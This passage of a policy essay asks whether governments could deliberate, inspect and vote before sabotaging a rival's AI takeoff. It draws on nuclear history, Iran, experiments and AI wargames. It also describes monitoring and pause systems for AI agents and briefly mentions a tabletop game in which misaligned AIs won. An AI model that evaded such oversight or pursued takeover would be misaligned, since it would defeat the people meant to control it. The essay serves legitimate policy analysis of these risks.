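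In the MIRI essay on MAIM, Abecassis calls this argument circular. A state threatens to sabotage its rival if the rival crosses a red line, such as starting a recursion. The rival will take the threat seriously only if it believes the state would notice. But the state cannot reliably monitor that red line without inspections, which the threat was supposed to obtain.

Abecassis sees one way out, in which a state demands inspections and threatens to attack ordinary AI projects, or targets unrelated to AI, if the rival refuses. Everyone could see whether the rival had complied. But Abecassis says that such a threat appears to be unprecedented and that states have reason to resist blackmail. The state would also have to scrutinize any access it won this way.

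The objection is strong against a threat to sabotage the rival only if it has definitely crossed the red line, but weaker if the state might act on suspicion. The state could then sabotage a rival with nothing to hide by mistake, and accepting an inspection would be that rival's best way to prevent this. The state could frighten such a rival without monitoring the red line well, and poor monitoring might even frighten it more. But this leverage works best on innocent rivals, because a rival that really had begun a recursion would gain nothing from an honest inspection.

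A refusal might therefore seem to prove guilt. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a rival strengthens its defences and ignores demands for transparency, even after milder acts of sabotage, other states will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions and could justifiably consider more serious measures.

But an innocent state also has reasons to refuse. It may want to protect military secrets or avoid looking weak, and its companies will not want foreign officials to see their best research. Anthropic gave METR access, but kept most of the best evidence out of the public report.

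A rival's refusal to admit inspectors is good evidence of a takeoff only if inspections are easy and safe enough that innocent states would normally accept them. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has begun a takeoff, and that a rival that had begun one would refuse inspectors 90% of the time. If an innocent rival would refuse 60% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of a takeoff only to 39%. If an innocent rival would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises it to 79%.

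Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could make inspections safer. A human inspector might remember or deliberately leak a valuable secret, but an AI inspector could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility was building a dangerous new model. The idea is speculative, as they acknowledge, and both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI.

The other way to avoid this circular problem is to choose a red line that outsiders can monitor without much help. Abecassis prefers much earlier lines, based on the manufacture of advanced chips or the number of chips in one place, and the draft treaty takes this approach. Hendrycks and Khoja also think inspections could help states enforce earlier red lines with wider safety margins. An earlier line would give a state more time to deliberate, but it would also restrict many projects that would never produce superintelligence.

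A guilty rival can stall by accepting the inspection in principle and then arguing about the date, the size of the team or which rooms are off limits. The chemical treaty limits this kind of delay by requiring access within 108 hours, whether or not the two sides have agreed on a boundary. Without a treaty, the argument could go on indefinitely. If the window lasted seven months, the six-month budget would leave one month to spare, and a six-week dispute would exceed that.

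A state could respond by setting a deadline and treating further delay as a refusal. That would limit the time lost, but a missed deadline, like an outright refusal, may prove little. An innocent rival with a slow bureaucracy could miss it too.

### Stopping quickly and proving it slowly

Stalling would be much less useful if the rival had to stop its AI work while the two sides talked. Leading developers can stop quickly. By November 2026, OpenAI could halt its research models' output within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The control system covers the AI agents that OpenAI runs during training and evaluation, and it is designed so that model output stops even if the system fails.

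Deciding to stop takes longer but can still be quick. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools that are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Going from detection to pause should therefore take about an hour.

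OpenAI can stop when it is in doubt, because it would lose some time and money if the pause proved needless. A state that sabotaged a foreign project whenever it was in doubt could start a war. The company's one-hour rule is therefore a good model for a government that has received a warning about its own country's AI, but not for one considering sabotage.

A rival would still want proof that the work had stopped. Scher and colleagues explain that this is hard to get because current tools for monitoring chips remotely probably have security flaws that the chips' owner could exploit. Inspectors would therefore have to stay on site, or the chips would have to stay switched off. They also think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing forbidden work, such as AI research. A red line based on recursion would therefore be harder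 to verify than one based on training, because recursion consists of models doing AI research.

If a developer switched off a whole data centre, outsiders could see some of the effects, such as lower electricity use, less heat and less data traffic. But a company with millions of customers would be reluctant to do this for a month to satisfy a foreign government. If it stopped only its research, inspectors would have to work out what each group of chips was doing, and the company might restart the research as soon as they left. Stopping the work could take 35 seconds and getting inspectors inside could take several days, but inspectors would have to stay permanently to make sure the work didn't restart.

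This gap weakens an otherwise attractive compromise in which the rival pauses and the threatening state waits. A rival that stopped at once could still face sabotage because it could not prove in time that it had stopped, and one that only claimed to have stopped could keep working during the wait.

### Would a known brake invite a sprint?

If a rival knows that a state must demand an inspection and hold a vote before it acts, the rival can plan around those steps. In the time budget, they would give the rival six months instead of 4.5 to put its project beyond reach. A developer that would normally take seven months might cut its safety tests to finish in under six, but might not try if it had only 4.5. Requiring these steps would then increase the danger of losing control of the AI as well as the danger of domination.

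Suppose a rival thinks it would need between three and nine months to finish if it hurried, with every length equally likely. Its chance of finishing before sabotage could stop it is 25% without the brakes and 50% with them. A government that would gamble on a 50% chance of success but not on a 25% chance would be deterred only if there were no brakes.

The case for delays, votes and inspections rests on a different fear, that of a rival that has not begun a takeoff but may worry that someone will think it has. If a rumour could bring sabotage within days, the rival has good reason to hide its data centres, prepare its own attack and trust nobody's assurances. It has less reason to do so if it knows it will have a month to answer an accusation. The strategist Thomas Schelling made the general point in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step deters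 them only if they believe they will be safe if they stop.

Both effects are plausible, and their relative size probably changes over time. Before any takeoff begins, every alarm is false, so a known brake mostly protects against mistakes. As developers approach a recursion, more alarms may be real and the temptation to sprint grows. A rival would still struggle to exploit a six-week brake, because it would have to predict the length of its own takeoff quite accurately.

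A government could keep its brake secret to avoid encouraging a rival to sprint. It would still catch some of its own mistakes, but the brake would not reassure a rival that didn't know about it. Even a public brake reassures a rival only if the rival expects the government to follow it in a crisis. Outsiders can see whether the US Congress has held a public vote, but would find it much harder to confirm that Chinese leaders had waited a month in private.

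The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues describes sabotage and military attack as a last resort. Members should normally first try measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council, though this requirement does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The drafters chose short deadlines for resolving disputes in the hope that members would wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from acting if it thinks its safety requires it.

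The exception reduces both the incentive to sprint and the reassurance, because a rival cannot count on a long delay. A state that suspected a takeoff would nearly always see it as time-sensitive, so the exception could apply in most of the cases the earlier steps were meant for.

### No moment for deliberation

International law has a rule about how little time a state must have left before it can attack in self-defence. In December 1837, during a rebellion in Canada, British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and seized and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been supplying the rebels. Britain claimed self-defence. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied in 1841 that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

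Lawyers still use the *Caroline* test to judge whether a state may use force before an attack has reached it. A strike on a rival's data centre would have great difficulty passing. A takeoff is not an armed attack, and if the main fear is what the rival might do with superintelligence later, the strike is preventive. The test also requires that the threat leave no moment for deliberation, and a state with time for a month of inspections clearly has one. The test would be less of an obstacle to covert hacking that did no physical damage, because that might not count as a use of force.

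The test depends on whether the danger left time to deliberate, so a state cannot meet it by refusing to use the time it had. Webster also wrote that Britain would have to show that warning the people on the boat was impracticable or would have been useless, and that its forces could not have waited for daylight. An inspection demand is a warning of this kind. If the rival refused it and time to act was running out, the state would have a better case than if it had never asked.

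The British and American governments have adopted a looser reading, in which one factor is whether the state is likely to have another chance to defend itself. This reading fits the argument for sabotage better, since the last chance to stop a takeoff might come months before the rival could use its superintelligence. The state would still need to show that an armed attack was coming and that this was its last chance to prevent it.

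Scher and colleagues would address the problem by having treaty members agree beforehand not to treat a necessary and proportionate attack on a forbidden project as aggression, and not to retaliate for it. They invoke the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter and argue that the speed of superintelligence may require states to act pre-emptively. The attacker would have to state publicly what it had targeted and when it would stop, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Countries outside the treaty would not have agreed to these terms.

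For everyone else, the *Caroline* test delays the use of force without setting a fixed waiting period. A state should keep checking, warning and negotiating for as long as it safely can, and use force only when no time is left. The last safe moment to act may be fairly clear when a missile is on its way, but in a takeoff nobody would know when it was until it had passed.

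## What do past crises and exercises show about deciding in time?

Governments have often believed they had little time left to stop another country from getting nuclear weapons, and historians can now compare some of those beliefs with what happened.

### The United States and the Chinese bomb

From 1961 to 1964, American officials debated whether to attack China's nuclear programme. One adviser recalled that President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test could be the worst event of the decade. In January 1963, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA director that the president would find a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up the programme.

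Bundy said in 1988 that the discussions about stopping China's nuclear program had been only talk, but Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that the Pentagon drew up a plan for air attacks, the CIA studied a commando raid, and diplomats asked the Soviet Union to help. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, mentioned an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities in a diary entry about a June 1963 White House meeting. The government's official documentary history left that passage out, according to Unredacted's *the possibility of an accidental drop on chinese nuclear facilities* (2014).

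Officials considered all this while knowing little about the programme. Their intelligence agencies repeatedly estimated when China would test its first bomb:

| Date of the estimate | When analysts expected the first test |
|---|---|
| December 1960 | Most probably in 1963 |
| April 1962 | Probably after 1963, perhaps by several years |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 at the soonest, but later in 1964 or in 1965 if China met normal difficulties |
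| August 1964 | After the end of 1964 |
| 15 October 1964 | At any time, and within six to eight months |

China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964.

The analysts went wrong mainly because they assumed that China would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had for their first bombs. They concluded that a site at Baotou was a plutonium reactor because it resembled a French one. China was instead enriching uranium at Lanzhou. American officials thought the Lanzhou plant had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages it would need, when it was only months from making enough uranium for a weapon.

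Some people had better evidence. Taiwan's intelligence services believed in 1963 that Lanzhou was already running. Two nuclear advisers told the CIA that it was wrong to assume China's bomb would use plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, pointed to a new tower at the test site and to a report that China's premier had told the leader of Mali to expect a test in October. CIA analysts saw the same tower in August 1964, but they thought China did not have enough plutonium, so they concluded that it must have prepared the site early.

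More time would have helped only if the analysts had used it to question their assumption about plutonium. An agency that expects a takeoff to need ever more chips could make a similar mistake about a project that advances through better algorithms. Of the checks that slow a decision to allow deliberation, independent review is best suited to catching this kind of error, since people like Whiting had already noticed the mistake about plutonium.

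### Three years of deliberation

Kennedy first raised China's nuclear programme with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in June 1961, but nobody in the American government prepared a full analysis of it for two years. In February 1963 the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how to pressure China into accepting a nuclear test ban, and they did not reply until the end of April. Their options ranged from propaganda to using a tactical nuclear weapon, but General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, called overt force unrealistic because China might retaliate and might break any promise it made under pressure.

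The chiefs then received a request on 31 July for a conventional attack plan, which they finished in mid-December. The plan required so many flights that they suggested considering a nuclear attack instead.

Leaders' questions exposed other weak plans. In September 1963, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed sending commandos against China's nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou without losing the planes. He wanted better intelligence first, to avoid another failure like the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Baotou was also the wrong main target. A team from Taiwan might have destroyed it, but the United States would have needed a second, nearly simultaneous attack to stop the site at Lanzhou.

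The most important work came from Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff. In October 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia for the foreseeable future. He reasoned that American forces could devastate China but China could not do the same to the United States, and that China's leaders mostly wanted a weapon to deter attacks on their own territory. Robert Komer, a White House official, concluded that if Johnson was right, the United States had less reason to attack.

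*An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (Robert Johnson, 1964) then examined the attack itself. The study took roughly half a year, about as long as the whole illustrative time budget for a takeoff, but nobody was treating it as an emergency.

Johnson agreed that an early attack would be better than a late one. Once China had a stockpile, the United States would have to attack airfields and missile sites as well as factories to be safe from retaliation. After a test, other countries would also increasingly accept China as a legitimate nuclear power.

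But Johnson advised against it. American planes might miss undiscovered sites, and the attack would delay China's program by a few years at best. Washington would then have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. The Chinese bomb did not seem dangerous enough to justify the political damage and the risk of war. In terms of the earlier calculation, Johnson accepted a high chance of losing the chance to attack because he thought that loss would do little harm and an attack would do a lot.

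Bundy was not persuaded and still favoured preventive action. But after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, the decision belonged to President Lyndon Johnson, who wanted to avoid a war with China. On 15 September 1964, Johnson's top advisers agreed that it would be better to let the test happen than to attack alone and without provocation, and Johnson approved this the same day.

According to the National Security Archive, the advisers had ruled out a preemptive strike only provisionally and would have reconsidered if fighting had broken out with China. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* quotes a record of the meeting that also mentions possible joint action with the Soviet Union, including a warning to China or even a joint preventive attack. Ten days later Bundy raised the idea of joint action with the Soviet ambassador, who was not interested.

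China tested its bomb 31 days after the September meeting. The August estimate had implied that at least three and a half months remained, though the CIA's director was already telling NATO to expect a test within 60 days. If the advisers had deliberated for another two months, China would have tested before they finished.

The decision did not depend on the date, however. Burr and Richelson attribute the restraint to the Soviet refusal, to President Johnson's fear of a wider war during the conflict in Vietnam and, less certainly, to the coming election. They think the State Department's analysis probably helped too. Delay gave Robert Johnson time to write the studies, but the restraint was also partly luck, because a more cautious president took office in the meantime. Nobody can know what Kennedy would have done.

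### After the test

China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not use its new status to attack its neighbours. The officials who had predicted a cautious nuclear China were much closer to the truth than Kennedy and Bundy. Burr and Richelson think an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good.

The test still had harmful consequences. George Rathjens, an arms control official, had argued that Robert Johnson gave too little weight to the chance that destroying China's programme would discourage other countries from building bombs. India, which had fought a border war with China in 1962, tested a nuclear device in 1974.

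In spring 1965, American officials again thought they were running out of time to act. Naval intelligence predicted that China was only a few years from having a submarine that could fire nuclear missiles at American territory, and Navy officials proposed sinking the first one on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s, so the Navy would have risked a war to remove a threat that was more than 15 years away.

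This history is good evidence that a frightened government can be wrong about when a threat will arrive and how dangerous it will be. It is weaker evidence that waiting is safe, because the United States remained far stronger than China after the test and could deter it. A state that expected a rival's superintelligence to disable its own nuclear forces could not count on deterrence. Burr and Richelson deny that the case shows restraint is always best.

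### Iran's breakout time

Iran's nuclear programme provides a more recent record, in which governments published their estimates and eventually did attack. Breakout time is how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It does not include building the bomb, which would take months or longer. Public American estimates changed enormously:

| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
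| November 2007 | US intelligence agencies | Enough uranium for a bomb probably some time between 2010 and 2015 |
| April 2014 | Secretary of State John Kerry | About 2 months |
| July 2015 | US government, under the new nuclear deal | At least 12 months |
| February 2023 | Pentagon official Colin Kahl | About 12 days |
| July 2024 | Secretary of State Antony Blinken | 1 or 2 weeks |
| May 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | Probably less than a week |

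The terms of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal did depend on the estimated breakout time. Negotiators limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stocks so that breakout would take at least a year, giving other countries time to respond. The estimate fell again after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran expanded its enrichment.

After that, breakout time was a poor guide to when anyone would act. Kahl estimated that by February 2023 Iran could make the uranium for a bomb in less than two weeks, but this short window did not force an attack then. Israel attacked in June 2025, more than two years later, and the United States joined in nine days after that. During those two years Iran is not known to have made any weapons-grade uranium for a bomb.

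Other things had changed by June 2025. Israel had damaged Iran's air defences the previous autumn, which made an attack easier. President Donald Trump had set a 60-day deadline for negotiations, and Israel attacked on the 61st day. Israel also said it had evidence that Iran was working on the weapon itself. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, but Trump publicly rejected their judgement.

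The American decision also shows that an announced pause can give little protection. On 19 June 2025, the White House said that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to attack. American bombers struck within three days. After this, a rival might not trust a government's promise to deliberate for a month before sabotage.

The attacks made later decisions harder to check, because Iran cut back its cooperation with the IAEA and inspectors could no longer confirm where its most enriched uranium was. The 2025 strikes had already badly damaged Iran's main enrichment plants when the United States and Israel attacked again in 2026, so a short breakout time explains the second attack even less well than the first.

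Breakout estimates measured what Iran could do, but the decision to attack depended more on what leaders thought Iran intended and on how vulnerable it was. Similarly, a rival might have the chips and models needed to start an intelligence recursion, yet go years without starting one. Reports that it was weeks away could be accurate that whole time.

Even so, Iran was an easier case than AI would be, because AI has no measure comparable to breakout time. Anyone who knew the number of centrifuges and the size of the uranium stock could calculate Iran's breakout time, and inspectors measured both for years. Enrichment is also a physical bottleneck with a known end point, and a country that reaches it still has to build the bomb.

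### Deciding under time pressure

During the Cuban missile crisis, the extra days were useful even though photographs had confirmed the threat on the first day. On 16 October 1962, when Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, the discussion centred on air strikes, and he said that the United States would certainly take the missiles out. He kept the discovery secret for six days while his advisers argued. By 20 October he had come to prefer a naval blockade, which left the Soviet Union time to back down. The earlier calculation of how long to wait counts only what a state learns about whether the threat is real, so it leaves out the benefit of choosing a better response.

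Laboratory experiments do not clearly show that hurrying makes leaders more aggressive. In 2012, the psychologist David Rand and colleagues published an experiment in which groups of four strangers decided how much money to give to a common pool. Across all participants, people told to decide within ten seconds gave 8.6 percentage points more than people who had to wait at least that long.

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) then organised a replication in 21 laboratories with more than 3,000 participants. The difference was practically zero, at −0.37 percentage points, but about two thirds of the people under time pressure missed the ten-second limit, which makes the result harder to interpret. Among people who obeyed the limits, the difference was about ten points. However, that comparison leaves out most of the people under pressure and could reflect differences between those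 who were able to answer quickly and those who weren't.

Another experiment is closer to the choice between sabotage and delay. In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) asked people to choose between sure amounts and gambles. When only losses were at stake, people with plenty of time tended to gamble, while people in a hurry tended to accept the sure loss. Time pressure had no such effect on choices between gains.

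This could make a state that fears a takeoff either more or less likely to sabotage its rival. Haste might push leaders towards sabotage if they see it as a predictable harm and waiting as a gamble with their country's future, but it might hold them back if they see sabotage as a gamble that could start a nuclear war. The participants were also playing for small sums and had seconds to decide alone, whereas a cabinet has advisers, usually at least a few hours, and members who can remind each other of what they have forgotten.

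### Exercises on AI rivalry

Games about AI are closer to the subject than the historical cases, but they lack real stakes. In Intelligence Rising, typically four teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and leading technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. The developers based their published findings on what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years.

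Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis exercise in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

Races between companies are common in games of Intelligence Rising. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to keep the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. These reports support the fear of preventive attack, but Axios gives no rate, and facilitators may remember a war better than an uneventful game. Disrupting chip supplies in the games slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

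In exercises based on *AI 2027* and in a similar game, Abecassis saw sabotage slow both sides without stopping either. The MIRI essay describes this as a stable dynamic and adds that even physical strikes did not halt AI development. Players sabotaged each other repeatedly rather than making one irreversible choice, so missing one opportunity mattered less than the argument for immediate action assumes.

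However, a facilitator or rulebook determines how much damage each act does in such a game. If the designers believe that sabotage only causes delays, the players will find the same.

The starting assumptions matter just as much in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise. Players act as governments, AI companies and the AI, whose goals may not match human ones. In one session, an unusually alarmed and competent American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China's government was the alarmed and competent one, and it considered both American dominance and the risk of human extinction unacceptable, but the AIs won easily. Two games cannot establish much, but they fit the idea that a state's power to stop a rival can matter more than how early it becomes worried.

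RAND has run the largest series of these exercises. Its researcher Rich Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions, each using one of nine crisis scenarios about AGI. Policymakers, researchers and people from industry spent more than 1,400 player hours on them, which is about 13 players per session.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as the president's most senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was responsible before responding. This is limited evidence that people in such a meeting want to investigate before they act, at least when the culprit is unclear. If the cause might be an AI that nobody controls, retaliating against a foreign government could be a mistake even if the damage is real.

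Players in these sessions do not face a realistic chance of a false alarm. *Infinite Potential*, a companion report by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), explains that each scenario is both an immediate crisis and a sign that transformative AI is on its way. The players therefore know that the designers have shown them something important. An intelligence service's main difficulty would be picking out the one report that mattered from the many that turned out to mean nothing.

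A two-hour exercise also has time for one emergency meeting but not for a month of inspections or a vote. The players are volunteers who go home afterwards whatever they decide. They might be more careful if they had to answer for a war, or more aggressive if they believed their country was about to lose everything.

A state that paused to check a report could cause a misunderstanding like the one in Swaine's simulation, though that one did not concern AI. While it deliberated, the state would probably strengthen its networks, move some forces and prepare its sabotage in case the report was true. The rival could mistake those precautions for the start of an attack.

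## Can a state gain time to deliberate?

A government with too little time to deliberate could try to gain more by slowing its rival down, drawing its red lines earlier, or settling part of the decision in advance. It could also prepare for a rival's superintelligence well enough that acting too late would not be a disaster.

### Slowing the rival down

Mild sabotage looks like a compromise between attacking and waiting. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that a state start low on the escalation ladder, to show the rival that it is increasingly alarmed and willing to go further. They think an early act of sabotage can make clear what the state will not accept, if talks have failed to do so. The rival must also divert money and staff to defence, which leaves less for research. If all goes well, the rival slows down and becomes more willing to negotiate.

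Even a short delay to the rival's project could give a state enough time to deliberate. An inspection demand and a vote add 1.5 months to the illustrative time budget. If mild sabotage took effect within the first 4.5 months and set the rival back by 1.5 months, the state could take both steps without lowering its chance of acting in time. If all window lengths in the range are equally likely, a one-month setback would prevent two thirds of the drop in that chance that the two steps would otherwise cause.

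A state that only wants six more weeks to check its evidence does not need to stop the rival for good, which makes one common criticism of sabotage less damaging. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis argues that the threat of a mere delay is too weak to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world. The threatening state would have to add punishments, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. This is a strong objection to relying on sabotage as a deterrent.

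A more serious problem is that sabotage can slow a rival without sending it a message. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if the target never learns who sabotaged it. Anonymous sabotage can still delay the project, but a rival that blames faulty chips or a third country doesn't learn what the saboteur won't tolerate. If the rival does know who did it, it can retaliate.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the sabotage would work, since nobody has tried it against a major AI project and the developer could move its training elsewhere. They also warn that it could start the war it was meant to postpone. In 2018 the first Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Most governments regard training an AI as a normal activity and attacking a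 data centre as an outrage, so a state that meant its attack as a restrained warning could look like an aggressor.

The earlier calculation gives a rough limit on the acceptable risk of war. Suppose a state is 30% sure that the threat is real, a real threat left unstopped does 100 units of harm, and full sabotage does 20. Mild sabotage would cut the chance of losing the window during deliberation from 50% to 20%, which would reduce the state's expected harm by 7.2 units (0.3 × 0.3 × 80). If a war would do 100 units of harm, mild sabotage is worthwhile only if its chance of starting one is below about 7%, assuming it does no other harm.

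Nobody knows how much delay mild sabotage would really cause. There are better estimates for physical strikes, at the other end of the ladder. One quantitative model combines a forecast of chip production, data on how each country's chips are distributed, and an estimate of how computing power leads to better algorithms. The modeller used it to see how far the destruction of computing power would delay superintelligence in the United States and China, and varied four things:

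- the share of a country's computing power that an attack destroys
- whether the attack also reduces the supply of new chips
- whether the destruction happens once or continues
- whether the victim then gives most of its surviving computing power to its leading developer.

In the model, a single attack on existing data centres did little to delay superintelligence, even when it destroyed 90% of a country's computing power, because each year's new chips add more capacity than the previous year's. Reducing the supply of chips caused much longer delays, but only when done early. Continuing destruction caused the longest delays. No attack in the final year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years, and the modeller suggests assuming that strikes in general would cause a delay of roughly one to five years.

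The victim's response could undo much of this delay. When the modeller assumed that the victim gave nine tenths of its surviving computing power to its leading developer, a fairly large attack caused almost no delay. A smaller attack could leave that developer with more computing power than if nobody had attacked, and so speed up its project.

The modeller concludes that strikes could not maintain a permanent stalemate, but even a one-year delay would be ample for a government that needs six weeks to deliberate. However, a delay of several years would require strikes on several dozen targets, many of them in a nuclear-armed country. Mazarr thinks the number would be in the hundreds, and that neither country could hit so many without nuclear weapons. Strikes on that scale would start a war, which is the decision the government wanted time to consider.

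The time gained would also be less useful for deliberation. The modeller expects the victim to disperse its AI projects into protected sites under military or intelligence control, where inspectors would be less welcome. These results come from a model that covers only the loss of computing power and assumes that the victim keeps building as fast as planned. But private investors might refuse to pay for data centres that a foreign state was likely to destroy, unless the government stepped in.

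Data centres have already been physically attacked. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, in response to the American attack on Iran. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in July Iran claimed to have carried out another attack, with cruise missiles.

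*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months after the attacks, Amazon's Bahrain region was still effectively offline and the company could not recover the data in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates. This is good evidence that a state can disable such sites for a long time, and that it may see them as legitimate targets in a war. But it is poor evidence about whether sabotage buys time, because Iran was already at war and hit cloud computing sites in third countries, for stated reasons unrelated to slowing AI research. Amazon, meanwhile, had committed $220 billion to infrastructure for 2026.

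A less destructive option is to steal the rival's model weights. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that this arguably maims the rival's project, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. The state would then have less to fear from waiting, and the rival would lose no equipment. But two states would have the dangerous AI, which would probably raise the risk that somebody loses control of it.

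### Drawing the line earlier

A state could also gain time by responding to an earlier sign of danger. Abecassis thinks that reacting to AI systems capable of recursion is as late as anyone could possibly react. He considers moving the red line back to the point at which a developer creates a model that could automate AI research, but sees three problems with this:

- A new model tends to improve at many things together, so a company that only wanted a better programming tool could cross the line by accident.
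- Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task.
- A model can pass a test and then become much more capable through further training or better tools.

Even the developer faces these difficulties, and a foreign government would have to deal with them from a distance. Abecassis prefers red lines on chip production and large concentrations of chips. These avoid the problems and come much earlier, because factories and data centres take a long time to build.

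A state could gain substantial time by setting its red line at the start of construction. Suppose a developer needs a year to build and equip the data centres for a recursion, and its rival would otherwise have a five-month window. The earlier red line would extend that window to 17 months, nearly three times the six-month budget that includes an inspection and a vote.

An early line would also cover many harmless projects. If 20 sites exceed a chip limit and one is preparing for a recursion, a state that sabotaged every violator would attack 19 harmless sites to stop the dangerous one. It would make more sense for a violation to lead to an inspection, and for the state to consider sabotage only if the inspectors found something alarming or the rival kept them out. The early line would then start the deliberation, and a later line could still mark when the state was prepared to act.

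Even this milder response could do a lot of harm, because the chips that could run AI researchers also run medical research, customer service and ordinary software. Abecassis accepts that his proposal would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, since it aims to prevent the most advanced AI from being built. This demands much more of a rival than asking it not to hand its research over to AI. He suggests combining threats with inducements, including credible promises to share the benefits of AI, which might make the demand easier to accept.

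Better algorithms would also make any fixed limit less effective over time. If software efficiency doubled every three months, then after a year a developer could do the work of 100,000 chips with about 6,000. States would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more businesses and be harder to monitor. Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic's training runs are modest in size suggests that limits on training runs already face this problem in practice. Limits on the total number of chips may last longer, because a fast recursion would need a lot of hardware for experiments.

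The greatest difficulty is that governments would have to agree to an early line before the danger was evident. This problem is more severe in the model of strikes, where attacks delay superintelligence most when leaders have the least evidence to justify them. A threat to sabotage a half-built data centre would be hard to believe if neither government was convinced that superintelligence was coming. By the time both were convinced, the data centres might already be full of chips.

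Current diplomacy is not moving towards such a red line. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that when the United States proposed the system in September 2026, it kept export controls on chips out of the talks. Two months later, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to the improvement in relations. The United States already limits China's access to chips to stay ahead, but an agreed red line would have to limit American chips as well.

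### Deciding in advance

A state can do some of the work of deliberation before a takeoff begins. Inspection is the clearest example. If inspectors already worked at a rival's largest data centres, the state would not need a month to get them in, and they might notice a takeoff sooner. Suppose they cut detection time from three months to one. With a month of analysis, a two-week vote and two weeks to carry out the sabotage, the total would be three months. A state without inspectors would need 4.5 months even if it skipped the vote, so standing inspections could save more time than the vote takes.

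Hendrycks and Khoja support inspections of this kind, along with ways to verify where chips are. They concede that states won't rush to set these up without a strong reason, but expect the threat of sabotage to be one. Abecassis calls this argument circular. The inspections would also have to cover undeclared sites, or a rival would do its most sensitive research elsewhere.

A joint off-switch would be more ambitious. It would give both governments a way to halt large AI projects in either country while they investigated an alarm. A false alarm would waste some computing time, and there would be less reason to fight.

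The two governments would find it hard to agree on who could use an off-switch. If either could act alone, it could shut down the other's AI industry during a dispute over trade or Taiwan. If both had to agree, a state that was hiding a recursion would refuse. The switch would also stop only the chips connected to it, so inspectors would first have to find all the important ones. An off-switch is therefore most plausible as an addition to an inspection system that already works.

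Governments could also agree on a standard of evidence. Suppose 10% of alarms are real, and a state has two independent sources, each of which confirms 80% of real takeoffs and 20% of false alarms. One confirmation raises the chance that the takeoff is real to 31%, and two raise it to 64%. A state that required both confirmations, rather than relying on one source, would act on 4% of false alarms instead of 20%, but it would miss 36% of real takeoffs instead of 20%.

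The benefit would be smaller if the same mistake affected several sources. In 1964, American analysts had several kinds of evidence about China's bomb but interpreted much of it using the same wrong assumption about plutonium. A good standard would therefore require sources that could fail in different ways, such as a human spy and a record of electricity use. It would also assign someone to argue for another explanation.

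*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the American government run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, who works there, has said that agencies including the Department of Defense should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures such as military strikes. If they did this now, officials would have to state their standard of evidence before they received a frightening report.

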